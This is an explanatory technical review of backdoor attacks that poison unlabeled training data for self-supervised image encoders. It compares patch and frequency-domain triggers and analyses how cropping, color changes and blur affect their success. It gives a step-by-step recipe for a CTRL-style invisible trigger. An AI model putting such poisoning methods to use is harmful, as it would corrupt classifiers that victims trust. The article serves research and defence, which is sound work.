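# Imperceptible, augmentation-robust backdoor triggers in self-supervised image pretraining

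## What is a backdoor in an image encoder trained without labels?

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its feature vector. Engineers build classifiers on top of encoders because a good encoder gives similar vectors to pictures of the same kind of object, such as trucks, and distinct vectors to pictures of other kinds, such as frogs. Self-supervised learning (SSL) trains an encoder on unlabeled images, using a task made from the images themselves. A backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker plants in the encoder. The encoder still gives ordinary images ordinary feature vectors, but it gives an image carrying a particular change, called the trigger, a feature vector typical of a class the attacker has chosen. A classifier built on the encoder then assigns the image to that class.

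The size of SSL training sets helps the attacker. In *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, He, Fan and colleagues (2019) trained an encoder on about 940 million public Instagram images, collected using about 1,500 hashtags. Anyone who can post pictures publicly has some chance of getting them into a training set like this. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* that inspecting such a large collection by eye would take about as much effort as labeling it. People use SSL largely to avoid that effort.

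### Training on two views of one image

The attacks mostly target contrastive learning, a family of SSL methods that give two altered copies of the same image similar features. The simplest of these methods is SimSiam, from *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020).

Take a photograph of a truck. The training program makes two views of it by augmentation, that is, by random changes. One view might be a crop of the cab with its colors shifted toward blue, the other a crop of the rear wheels in gray. The encoder f turns the views into two vectors, z₁ and z₂. A small additional network, the predictor h, takes z₁ and produces p₁, a guess at z₂. The loss is the negative cosine similarity between the guess and its target:

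D(p₁, z₂) = −(p₁ / ‖p₁‖) · (z₂ / ‖z₂‖)

It equals −1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The program then swaps the roles of the views and averages the two results:

L = ½ D(p₁, stopgrad(z₂)) + ½ D(p₂, stopgrad(z₁))

"Stopgrad" means that the program treats the vector as a constant when it computes how to adjust the network, so each term adjusts the network only through the guessing side. This prevents collapse, a useless solution in which every image gets the same vector and the loss reaches its minimum of −1. When Chen and He removed only the stop-gradient, the loss fell to −1 almost immediately. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the accuracy of a classifier built on the features fell from 67.7% to 0.1%, which is chance level.

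SimCLR and MoCo also push each image away from other images. SimCLR, introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020), takes those other images from the same training batch. MoCo, the method of He and colleagues, takes them from a running queue filled by a slowly updated second encoder. BYOL, introduced in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020), trains one network to predict the output of a slow-moving average of itself, without pushing images apart. Only SimCLR and MoCo are strictly contrastive, but the literature on backdoors applies the word to all four methods.

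The augmentations affect which features the encoder learns. Chen and colleagues found that no single augmentation was enough to produce good features, and that combining random cropping with color distortion worked especially well. Their explanation is that two crops of one photograph usually share the same mix of colors, so a network can match them by color alone and learn little about the objects. Distorting the colors prevents this. In general, training tends to make the encoder keep whatever survives in both views and ignore whatever the augmentations scramble, and a trigger in a training image has to pass through the same process.

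### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, gave names to the two tendencies at work. They scale every feature vector to length 1, so that all of them lie on the surface of a sphere in many dimensions. Alignment means that two views of one image lie close together on it. Uniformity means that the images as a whole spread evenly over it. Both have a formula, in which E stands for an average and lower values are better:

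L_align = E ‖f(x) − f(y)‖^α, where x and y are two views of one image

L_uniform = log E exp(−t ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²), where x and y are two images drawn independently

The constants α and t are positive numbers that the experimenter sets. Wang and Isola proved that, as the number of other images in the comparison grows without limit, the contrastive loss splits into two parts. Perfect alignment minimizes the first, and perfect uniformity, where an encoder can reach it, minimizes the second. With a finite set of images, training reaches a compromise between the two, because perfect alignment maps all views of an image to a single point and leaves gaps between the points, which rules out perfect uniformity.

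The proof covers losses that push images apart, as in SimCLR and MoCo. The terms "alignment" and "uniformity" apply more loosely to SimSiam and BYOL, though measurements give them some support. Chen and He found that SimSiam's features scatter over the sphere, with each coordinate varying about as much as it would for randomly scattered vectors. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, use both terms for SimSiam and attribute the spreading to the stop-gradient. They also argue that alignment can help an attacker by tying a trigger to the kind of picture it appears on, while uniformity hinders the attack by pushing apart the images that the attacker needs close together.

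### From encoder to classifier

An encoder has no class names. Those arrive later, when someone builds a downstream classifier with a smaller set of labeled images, usually in one of three ways:

- **Nearest neighbors.** The classifier stores the feature vectors of the labeled images and gives a new image the prevailing label among the closest ones. The encoder stays as it is.
- **Linear probe.** The engineer freezes the encoder and trains one linear layer on its feature vectors.
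- **Full fine-tuning.** The engineer trains the new layer and the encoder together, so the encoder's own weights change.

Under the first two methods, the classifier uses only the feature vector. If the encoder gives a triggered photograph of a frog a feature vector close to those of trucks, the classifier will label it a truck, even if the labels were chosen carefully. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can change the encoder.

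Papers measure success rates with different classifiers, which makes the published rates harder to compare. Saha and colleagues mostly trained a linear layer on 1% of the labels. Sun and colleagues by default used a nearest-neighbor classifier with the whole labeled training set. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, trained a small two-layer network on 50 labeled images per class.

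### The attack in numbers

The attacker first picks a target class, such as "truck", and collects pictures of trucks, called the reference data. The attacker then adds the trigger to these pictures, which turns them into poisons, and puts them where the victim will gather training images. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set made up of poisons. Once the encoder is in use, the attacker adds the trigger to any picture and expects it to be classified as a truck.

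Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of tiny color photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The usual poisoning rate is 1%, or 500 training images. All 500 come from the target class, which has 5,000 training images, so the attacker alters a tenth of that class. In datasets with more classes, the same 1% is a much larger share of the target class.

| Dataset | Training images | Images per class | Poisons at 1% | Share of the target class | ASR by chance |
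|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 10% | about 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 500 | 500 | 100% | about 1% |
| ImageNet-100 | about 130,000 | about 1,300 | about 1,300 | 100% | about 1% |

Sun and colleagues took their reference data from the training set and replaced the originals with poisoned versions. For CIFAR-100, where their target was "apple", this left the encoder no clean apple images to train on. An attacker who posts pictures on the web could hardly arrange that, so high success rates on the two 100-class datasets deserve some caution.

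The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the classifier assigns to the target class. Li and colleagues added the trigger to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, including the 1,000 already in the target class, so even a classifier with no backdoor scores around 10%. With clean encoders, they measured 9.9% for SimCLR, 12.2% for BYOL and 11.8% for SimSiam. An ASR of 20% is therefore a weak result on CIFAR-10, but about twenty times chance on a 100-class dataset.

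Clean accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on images without the trigger. The attacker wants it to match the accuracy of a classifier built on an unpoisoned encoder, since a noticeable drop would give the victim a reason to investigate.

### What the attacker can do

In the usual threat model, the attacker has some pictures of the target class, can add a small number of images to the training set, and can later place the trigger on the images to be misclassified. The victim runs the training honestly, and the attacker does not interfere with it. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the encoder, the classifier, or how the victim will train and fine-tune them. Sun and colleagues further assume that the attacker doesn't know the distribution of the victim's data. This assumption fits their main experiments poorly because the reference data came from the victim's own dataset,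 although they also ran tests with mixed data.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor during federated training, in which several parties build one encoder without pooling their data. A dishonest party can do this by sending in corrupted updates, according to the review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026).

Training-control attacks give the attacker much more power, because the attacker trains or alters the encoder directly. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) is the standard example. The attacker takes a clean, pretrained encoder and adjusts its weights so that triggered images get features similar to those of the reference images, while the reference images and ordinary images keep their original features. The attacker then republishes the encoder, for instance on GitHub. With an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and a downstream classifier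 for traffic signs, the ASR was 99%.

That figure is not a benchmark for data poisoning, because the attacker in *BadEncoder* writes the training objective and can directly require a link between trigger and target. A poisoner has to rely on someone else's objective to produce that link. Jia and colleagues note that their attack works only on people who take an encoder from an untrusted source, so using a trusted supplier is enough to prevent it. But a trusted supplier may still have trained on scraped images that were poisoned. Sun and colleagues call training control the less practical of the two attacks. This is fair for a victim who trains in-house, but someone who downloads an encoder from a stranger is exposed to both.

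### Two meanings of "clean"

In supervised learning, where every training image has a label, the simplest backdoor attacks falsify labels. The attacker adds a trigger to a picture of a frog and labels it "truck", so that the classifier learns to associate the trigger with that label. A person who looks at the picture and its label can see the error. In unlabeled data, the attacker adds the trigger to a real picture of a truck, and there is no label to check. If the training images have captions, the attacker can rewrite them to suit the target.

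A poison can also be clean in the sense that the picture looks untouched. Researchers often set a perturbation budget, written epsilon, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Sun and colleagues use 8/255, so no color value may move by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A poison can be clean in one sense without being clean in the other. The earliest attack in this field was clean in the first sense, but its changes to the picture were visible.

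### The first attack: a visible patch

Saha and colleagues began this line of research in 2021 with a visible trigger, a blurry colored square of 50 by 50 pixels. They pasted it at random positions on half the images of one class in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. This poisoned about 650 images, or 0.5% of the training set. They trained encoders on this data, built linear classifiers on them with clean labels, and tested them by pasting the square on every validation image. They repeated the experiment with ten pairs of trigger and target class.

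Instead of an ASR, they reported false positives, the number of images from other classes that the classifier put in the target class. Out of 4,950 such images, the average was 461 (about 9%) for MoCo v2, an improved MoCo; 1,442 (about 29%) for BYOL; and 830 (about 17%) for MSF, a relative of BYOL. Encoders trained on clean data produced only 13 to 23 false positives on the same patched images, so the poisoning did implant a backdoor. It did not reduce clean accuracy, which for MoCo v2 was 50.1% with the poisons and 49.9% without.

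The number of false positives varied widely around these averages. With BYOL, the target "gas mask" had 3,682 and "vacuum cleaner" only 289. With MSF, "Rottweiler" had 14, no more than with a clean encoder. The effect also depended on the poisoning rate. For MoCo v2, the average rose to 1,683 at a rate of 1% and was almost the same as the clean encoder's at 0.05%.

The poisons had little effect on two older SSL methods, which train the encoder to solve jigsaw puzzles or to recognize how far an image has been rotated. The methods' averages were 58 and 63. Neither method pulls two views of an image together, and Saha and colleagues suspected that this step made the backdoor possible.

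The patch trigger was thus easy to see and often failed. A later attack, CTRL by Li and colleagues, hides its trigger in an image's frequencies. Another, BLTO by Sun and colleagues, optimizes its trigger against a surrogate encoder, which stands in for the one the victim will train.

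## Why do most triggers fail when training uses random crops and color changes?

A trigger can fail because augmentation removes it, so the encoder rarely sees it, or because it resembles an augmentation, so training teaches the encoder to ignore it. Removal explains much of why visible patches fail. Invisible triggers borrowed from supervised learning are usually thought to fail because they resemble augmentations, but the evidence for this is weaker.

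### How cropping removes a patch

Suppose a 32×32-pixel CIFAR-10 image has a 5×5 patch in its lower-right corner, and the training program crops the image to 20×20. The crop's left edge can fall in 32 − 20 + 1 = 13 places, and so can its top edge, which gives 13 × 13 = 169 possible crops. Only one of them, the crop in the lower-right corner, contains the whole patch. If the patch were in the middle of the image, all 169 would contain it.

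A patch at a random position survives cropping more often than one in the corner. It has 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions, and any given 20-pixel crop fully contains 16 × 16 = 256 of them, or about 33%. With 500 poisoned images, each pass through the data produces 1,000 poisoned views. At this crop size, about 6 of those views would contain the whole patch if it were in the corner, compared with about 327 if it were placed randomly.

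Real training programs vary the size of the crop. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, a crop covered anywhere from 20% to 100% of the image. Large crops are more likely to include a patch in the corner. A 30-pixel crop, for example, keeps it in one of nine possible positions. Small crops often cut off part of even a centered patch, and a 15-pixel crop keeps the whole patch in only 121 of 324 positions. The program also enlarges each crop to the full image size, so a 5-pixel patch in a 20-pixel crop becomes 8 pixels wide. Color changes then alter most of the remaining patches. The program distorted the colors of 80% of views and turned 20% gray, leaving only 16% with their original colors.

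Li and colleagues tested the patch attack of Saha and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 1%. With the patch at random positions, the attack success rate (ASR) was 33.2% for SimCLR, 46.2% for BYOL and 53.1% for SimSiam. With the patch fixed in the lower-right corner, the ASR fell to 10.5%, 11.2% and 10.7%, about the same as for a clean encoder. On the two 100-class datasets, the ASR was 4% to 10% with random placement and about 1% with corner placement, which is again chance level.

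These results fit the crop calculation, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of cropping. Random placement also trains the encoder to recognize the patch anywhere in an image, which could help the attack by itself. Testing a patch fixed in the center would have separated the two effects, but Li and colleagues compared random placement only with corner placement.

Better evidence comes from an attack that avoids cropping. *GhostEncoder* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) reran BadEncoder, the training-control attack, with a white 10-pixel square fixed in the lower-right corner. The ASR was 99.7% on STL-10, a ten-class set of photographs. BadEncoder's objective compares the whole triggered image with a reference image, so the patch is always present. An encoder can therefore learn a corner patch if the patch appears often enough in training. A poisoner can also make up for patches lost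 to cropping by poisoning more images. The patch attack reached an ASR of 82% when *GhostEncoder* raised the poisoning rate to 5%.

The exact rates are less reliable than the gap between random and corner placement. Sun and colleagues reran the patch attack on CIFAR-10 at 1% and measured rates of only 20.8% for SimCLR, 17.0% for BYOL and 12.9% for SimSiam. SimSiam was the least vulnerable method in these experiments but the most vulnerable in those by Li and colleagues. The encoders also differed in clean accuracy, which was about 90% for Sun and colleagues and 80% for Li and colleagues.

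### Invisible triggers from supervised learning

A trigger that survives every crop can still fail because of the color changes. For example, if a trigger makes the whole picture 5% brighter, every crop will be brighter too. But training also changes the brightness of most views at random, typically by up to 40% in either direction, so the encoder learns to ignore brightness. It gives a slightly brightened picture of a frog the features of a frog, and the trigger has no effect.

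In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this idea to explain why triggers that work on supervised classifiers often fail on SSL encoders. They tested WaNet, which bends the image slightly; ISSBA, which uses a neural network to hide a string of text in the image; and two Instagram filters, Kelvin and Xpro2, which shift its colors. They also tested CTRL's frequency trigger, which Li and colleagues had designed for SSL.

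Zhang and colleagues tested the triggers with BadEncoder, an attack in which the attacker controls training. They replaced its usual patch with each trigger and attacked encoders pretrained with SimCLR. They tested most triggers on six combinations of pretraining and downstream data, and ISSBA on three, all with an encoder pretrained on ImageNet. For comparison, the table includes a visible patch used with DRUPE, another training-control attack.

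| Trigger | Average ASR | Lowest and highest ASR |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 10.9% | 5.2% to 18.0% |
| ISSBA | 11.0% | 5.1% to 18.0% |
| Xpro2 filter | 21.5% | 5.9% to 42.4% |
| Kelvin filter | 25.9% | 1.2% to 73.0% |
| CTRL's trigger | 29.3% | 3.3% to 98.0% |
| Visible patch (DRUPE) | 96.9% | 96.1% to 98.4% |

WaNet and ISSBA did no better than chance. Their highest figures come from SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits in which some digits are much more common than others. Wang, Yin and colleagues targeted the most common digit there, "1", and even a clean encoder put 21% of their triggered images in that class. The filters and CTRL's trigger sometimes worked very well, though their averages don't show it.

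The comparison with supervised learning is flawed because Zhang and colleagues changed both the attack and the kind of training. They attacked supervised classifiers by ordinary data poisoning and SSL encoders with BadEncoder. BadEncoder's objective never compares two augmented views, so if the encoder was insensitive to WaNet, it became so during pretraining, before the attack began.

The results therefore do not show how well these triggers would work as poisons. A poisoner has less power than someone who controls training, so WaNet would probably fail as a poison too. But the ranking of the triggers may not be the same for poisoning, since CTRL's trigger averaged only 29.3% in this test yet works as a poison in the experiments of Li and colleagues. The two kinds of attack are easy to confuse. For example, *FIDA* (2026), a paper on attacking face encoders, lists the attack by Zhang and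 colleagues under data poisoning, although their attacker manipulates the training itself.

Other training-control experiments support only part of the finding. Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *DSBA*, tested WaNet on nine combinations of datasets and again got low rates, from 4% to 16%. In the same experiments, CTRL's trigger reached 41% to 66%. GhostEncoder, which hides text in images much as ISSBA does, reached 96.6% on STL-10, 65.2% on traffic signs and 24.4% on SVHN, where the rate without a backdoor was 21.0%. Its designers found the strength of the hidden mark mattered and trained a stronger one for STL-10 than for the other two datasets. WaNet's failure seems well supported, but ISSBA may have failed partly because its mark was too weak.

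### The augmentation-overlap theorem

Zhang and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem. Let S be the set of augmentations used in training, and let s measure the similarity of two feature vectors, with a maximum of 1. They call an encoder f perfectly trained if

s(f(A₁(x)), f(A₂(x))) = 1 for every image x and all augmentations A₁ and A₂ in S.

The theorem states that nobody can inject a backdoor into such an encoder with a trigger that itself belongs to S.

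Suppose the trigger is a particular shift toward yellow, and the training program sometimes applies exactly that shift. A perfectly trained encoder gives all augmented versions of a frog photograph the same features, including the yellow version. A backdoor would have to give the yellow version features close to those of trucks and unlike those of other frogs, so this trigger cannot work on such an encoder.

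Taken literally, though, the assumption holds only for a useless encoder, because it covers every possible image and every augmentation, including crops. An image could combine the upper-left quarter of a frog photograph with the lower-right quarter of a truck photograph. One crop of this image would be identical to a crop of the frog photograph, and another to a crop of the truck photograph. A perfectly trained encoder gives both crops the same features, so it must also give the frog and the truck the same features. The same argument applies to any two photographs, so the encoder must have collapsed, giving every photograph the same features.

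A useful encoder can meet the condition only approximately, so the yellow frog's features will be close to those of other frogs but not identical. An attack might exploit the difference. The theorem describes what training pushes toward and doesn't guarantee that a trigger will fail in practice.

The theorem also fits data poisoning better than it fits BadEncoder, the attack used in the test, because the proof assumes the encoder is still perfectly trained after the attack. A victim who trains on poisoned images keeps pushing the encoder to ignore augmentations until training ends. In BadEncoder, the attacker changes the weights after pretraining and can undo what the encoder learned, and the theorem does not rule this out.

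### From "inside the set" to "close to it"

The theorem does not cover WaNet, which bends the image, or ISSBA, which hides text in it, because SimCLR's augmentations do neither. Zhang and colleagues list these augmentations as crops, horizontal flips, color changes and conversion to grayscale. To explain why WaNet and ISSBA also fail, they add a second claim, that a trained encoder ignores a wider range of changes than those used in training, including most small, invisible ones.

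Their evidence is that a SimCLR encoder struggled to separate WaNet images from augmented images, and a two-dimensional plot of the features showed the two groups mixed together. This is weak support, because mixed groups do not prove that the encoder gives a particular image the same features with and without the trigger. Triggers that work can also give this result. In a similar test, Wang, Hasan and colleagues found that images with CTRL's trigger were indistinguishable from augmented ones.

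The success rates raise two more problems for the idea that resemblance to augmentations is the main cause of failure. First, color change is a standard augmentation, so the color filters should have done worst, but they did better than WaNet and ISSBA, perhaps because they alter the image more strongly. Second, resemblance cannot explain why the same trigger succeeds in one test and fails in another. On encoders trained with SimCLR, with traffic signs as the downstream task, the Kelvin filter reached 73.0% when the pretraining data was STL-10 and 2.5% when it was CIFAR-10. CTRL's trigger reached 8.2% with STL-10 and 98.0% with CIFAR-10.

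Results from Zhang and colleagues' own attack, INACTIVE, give the explanation more support. INACTIVE optimizes a trigger partly by pushing the colors of triggered images away from those of augmented images. Without that part, the ASR fell from 99.6% to 67.8% on CIFAR-10, from 98.0% to 52.3% on traffic signs and from 99.8% to 62.6% on SVHN. Separation from the augmentations therefore seems to help. But the attack still worked more than half the time without that part, and pushing the colors apart may also have made the trigger stronger.

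A trigger is thus plausibly weaker if it resembles the augmentations, most clearly if it only changes colors. But this resemblance does not reliably predict which triggers will fail.

### Surviving augmentation without being one

The two explanations are compatible when we consider what the encoder can use to match two views of the same image, though they can seem to imply opposite choices of trigger. The cropping explanation implies that augmentation should leave the trigger unchanged, while the theorem implies that the trigger should differ from any augmentation.

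The attacker adds the trigger before the training program crops and recolors the image to make two views, so both views start with it. The trigger helps the model match the views if it is still recognizable in both and the program doesn't randomly make similar changes to other images. Most crops remove a corner patch, even though it is distinctive. A slight brightening survives every crop, but it is hard to distinguish from the random brightness changes made during training.

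A large patch in the center of the image would nearly meet both conditions, but anyone inspecting the poisoned images would see it. CTRL instead uses a faint pattern repeated across the whole image, which is harder to see. Every crop contains part of the pattern, and neither cropping nor changing colors produces such a pattern in a clean image. CTRL's success still depends on which augmentations the victim uses. When Sun and colleagues added blur, its ASR on ImageNet-100 fell to chance.

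## How does a frequency-domain trigger survive augmentation?

A frequency-domain trigger is a faint ripple across the whole image that stays recognizable after crops, flips and most color changes. In CTRL, Li and colleagues hide the ripple in an image's colors, where people are unlikely to notice it. Grayscale conversion removes the ripple, but training converts only a fifth of views. Blur also removes most of it, and Li and colleagues did not use blur in their experiments.

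### Brightness, color and waves

A color image usually stores a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, each between 0 and 255. A program can convert these into three other numbers. Y is the pixel's brightness. Cb and Cr describe its color, as the difference between its blue or red value and its brightness. In the version of this system that JPEG files use, the brightness is

Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

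People notice small changes in brightness more easily than small changes in color. An attacker who changes only the color channels, Cb and Cr, can therefore alter an image more before anyone notices.

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites each of these channels as a sum of waves. A channel of 32 by 32 pixels needs 1,024 waves, one for each pair of frequencies u and v from 0 to 31. The value of the pixel in row i and column j, counting from 0, is

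f(i, j) = Σ F(u, v) · c(u) cos[(i + ½)πu / 32] · c(v) cos[(j + ½)πv / 32]

The sum runs over all pairs (u, v), and the coefficient F(u, v) is the strength of each wave. The constant c is √(1/32) for frequency 0 and √(2/32) for every other frequency. u is the number of half-waves between the top and bottom of the image, and v is the number between its left and right sides, so a wave of frequency u repeats every 64/u pixels. Low frequencies describe broad areas of color, and high frequencies describe fine detail. If an attacker changes one coefficient and reverses the transform, a faint wave appears across almost the whole channel.

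### How CTRL makes a poison

CTRL's trigger comes from FTrojan, an attack on supervised learning that Wang, Yao and colleagues describe in *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*. FTrojan's trigger consists of two waves in the color channels, one at the middle frequency, (15, 15), and one at the highest, (31, 31). The choice of frequencies was a compromise, because higher-frequency waves are harder for people to see but easier for a smoothing filter to erase.

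With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, FTrojan reached an attack success rate of 99.97%, or 99.90% with either wave alone. But FTrojan could use labels to tie the trigger to its class.

Li and colleagues applied the same recipe to unlabeled images of the target class:

1. Convert the image from red, green and blue to Y, Cb and Cr.
2. Apply the DCT to Cb and Cr, leaving Y as it is.
3. Add 50 to the coefficients at frequencies 15 and 31 in both channels.
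4. Reverse the DCT and convert the image back to red, green and blue.

At test time the attacker adds 100 instead of 50, because only the poisons have to pass an inspection of the training data.

For frequencies above 0, the two constants in the formula multiply to 2/32, or 1/16, and a cosine never exceeds 1. Adding 50 to one coefficient therefore changes a pixel's Cb or Cr value by at most 50/16, or about 3 levels out of 255. Where the two waves reinforce each other, the change reaches about 5 levels.

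Converting back to red, green and blue enlarges the change to at most about 9 levels in the blue value, slightly more than the 8 levels that Sun and colleagues allow their own trigger. Because Cb and Cr rise and fall together, the poisoned image has a fine ripple that alternates between slightly purple and slightly green.

### A parallel attack that picks its frequencies

*Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (Yue, Liang and colleagues, 2022) also plants frequency triggers in SSL encoders, but uses an algorithm to choose the frequencies. The algorithm passes images of the target class through a smoothing filter and shortlists the 50 frequencies whose coefficients change least. From these it picks the few whose coefficients vary most from image to image. The attack then sets each chosen coefficient to a fixed value, whereas CTRL adds a fixed amount. The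 change to the pixels therefore depends on the image, so a defense that looks for one repeated pattern has more difficulty finding the trigger.

For the target class "automobile" in CIFAR-10, the algorithm chose the frequencies (1, 10), (1, 9) and (0, 10). These frequencies produce stripes that repeat every 6 or 7 pixels, much coarser than CTRL's ripple. The stripes also change brightness, so grayscale conversion does not erase them. The ASR on CIFAR-10 was 92.1% with SimCLR and 91.6% with MoCo v2.

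These rates are higher than CTRL's, but the comparison is unreliable because Yue and colleagues do not report a poisoning rate and their trigger is much more visible. They measured visibility by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when two images are more alike. Their poisoned images averaged 24.1 on CIFAR-10, which corresponds to a typical change of about 16 levels per color value. Wang, Yao and colleagues measured 40.9 for FTrojan, or about 2 levels.

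### One augmentation at a time

Cropping leaves part of the ripple in every view, but enlarging the crop afterward stretches the waves. The smallest crops, at 20% of a CIFAR-10 image, are about 14 pixels wide, so enlarging them to 32 pixels makes every wave about 2.2 times as long. Half of all crops cover at least 60% of the image, and enlarging these makes the waves at most about 1.3 times as long. The encoder therefore learns the ripple at a range of wavelengths, many of them close to the original one used at test time. The finer wave is strongest in the middle of the image and nearly absent at the edges, so a crop from a corner contains less of it.

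Flipping an image from left to right has little effect on the trigger. For an odd frequency such as 15 or 31, the mirror image of the wave is the same wave with its peaks and troughs exchanged. The flip therefore swaps the purple and green pixels but leaves the texture the same.

Color changes alter the ripple's strength and tint but don't remove its alternation from one pixel to the next. Changing the saturation by up to 40% in either direction turns a wave 3 levels high into one between about 2 and 4 levels high. Brightness and contrast changes scale it similarly, and a hue shift replaces purple and green with neighboring colors.

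Grayscale conversion removes the trigger. It keeps only the luminance channel (Y), which CTRL leaves unchanged, so a poisoned image and its original have the same grayscale version, apart from rounding. If each view has a 20% chance of conversion, both views keep the trigger in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs, exactly one keeps it in 32%, and neither does in 4%.

Gaussian blur does more damage because it replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The parameter σ sets how far the averaging reaches. In a fine wave, a purple pixel has green neighbors, so the average is close to zero. The table shows how much of each wave's height would remain in a 32-pixel image, according to the standard blur formula.

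| | Frequency 15 | Frequency 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength in the whole image | 4.3 pixels | 2.1 pixels |
| Wavelength in the smallest crop, enlarged | 9.5 pixels | 4.6 pixels |
| Height left in the whole image, σ = 0.5 | 65% | 33% |
| Height left in the whole image, σ = 1 | 11% | less than 0.1% |
| Height left in the smallest crop, σ = 1 | 65% | 16% |

The ripple survives blurring better in small crops because augmentation enlarges them first, which stretches the waves, and blurring weakens long waves less than short ones. The views that most resemble a test image lose nearly all of the ripple.

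### CTRL's success rates without blur

At a poisoning rate of 1%, and with no blur among the augmentations, Li and colleagues measured these rates:

| ASR of CTRL | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |

All nine rates are far above chance and higher than those of the visible patch in the same experiments. Clean accuracy stayed within 1.5 percentage points of that of unpoisoned encoders. The ASR of at least 99% on CIFAR-10 claimed in the paper's abstract required a much stronger trigger at test time than the one used for the table.

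Differences of 10 or 20 points between these rates may mean little. Li and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing which target-class pictures to poison: at random, near the center of the class in feature space, or spread across the class. Poisoning 1% of CIFAR-100 uses up the entire target class, so all three methods should have selected the same pictures, unless the attacker's reference data included images from elsewhere. Yet the ASR for SimSiam was 83.9% with random pictures, 78.6% with central ones and 53.9% with spread-out ones, and for BYOL it ranged from 42.3% to 64.7%. If the poisoned pictures were the same, these gaps reflect variation between training runs.

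On CIFAR-10, where the attacker has a choice, random selection worked best for all three SSL methods. With SimCLR it reached 85.3%, against 57.1% for central pictures and 31.2% for the spread-out selection. Li and colleagues suggest that a random sample represents a simple class well. Given how much results varied on CIFAR-100, some of this advantage could be luck.

The poisoning rate has a clearer effect. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the ASR was about 24% with 50 poisoned images (a rate of 0.1%), close to 50% with 250 (0.5%) and 85% with 500 (1%). The paper mistakenly gives the middle count as 100. On CIFAR-100, 50 poisoned images produced an ASR of 12%, about twelve times chance. In a dataset of this size, a few dozen poisoned images are therefore enough for a weak backdoor, but a reliable one needs several hundred.

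### What happens when the victim adds blur

Blur is a common augmentation, and adding it was one of the changes MoCo v2 made to the original MoCo. When Sun and colleagues added Gaussian blur to SimSiam training on ImageNet-100, CTRL's ASR fell from 35.6% to 1.0%.

In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness on CIFAR-10 with four SSL methods. During training, they blurred half of all views, with σ between 0.1 and 2.

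| ASR of CTRL on CIFAR-10 | With blur | Without blur |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 22.0% | 81.1% |
| BYOL | 13.4% | 67.9% |
| SimSiam | 13.4% | 68.5% |
| MoCo v2 | 11.2% | 40.1% |

On ImageNet-100 with blur, one group measured success rates for CTRL between 0.1% and 4.7%. CTRL's success rates also differ between papers for other reasons, but each pair of figures here comes from a single research group. The two groups got the same result on different datasets, so the effect of blur is one of the better-supported findings about this attack.

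Victims have no clear reason to leave blur out of their augmentations. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Chen, Gui and colleagues, encoders trained without it lost about 2 to 3 points of clean accuracy. On ImageNet-100, Sun and colleagues found that encoders trained without blur were 1 to 3 points more accurate.

Losing the ripple in blurred views does not seem enough to explain the collapse. Chen, Gui and colleagues used about 2,500 poisons on CIFAR-10. They describe this as a rate of 0.5%, but it is 5% of the training set and half of the target class. With SimSiam, neither view is blurred a quarter of the time, and neither is converted to grayscale 64% of the time. Each pass through the data therefore produced about 2,500 × 0.25 × 0.64 = 400 pairs in which both views kept the ripple intact.

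Li and colleagues had only 500 × 0.64 = 320 intact pairs per pass, and an ASR of 74.9%. They trained for 500 passes, while the later experiment used 300, so the later experiment had three quarters as many intact pairs in total. Its ASR was 13.4%. Judging by the effect of the poisoning rate, a reduction of a quarter should have lowered CTRL's ASR much less than that.

A likely explanation is that blur also changes what the encoder learns from clean images. The encoder must match blurred views with sharp ones for all 50,000 training images, which trains it to ignore fine detail. The trigger would then fail even in a sharp image, because the ripple changes only the kind of detail that blur randomly removes. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

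### Would a coarser ripple survive?

If fineness is the problem, a trigger with longer waves should resist blur. Evidence for this comes from supervised learning. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a trigger that makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker in a chessboard pattern. It closely resembles CTRL's wave at frequency 31, but changes brightness instead of color. With 20 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and a change of 10 levels per pixel, the ASR was 95.7%.

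They then preprocessed the images with a 3×3 Gaussian blur. The ASR stayed at 96.0% with σ = 0.5 but fell to almost zero with σ = 1 or 2. This agrees with the blur's calculated effect on the checkerboard, which keeps about a third of its contrast at σ = 0.5 and less than 1% at σ = 1.

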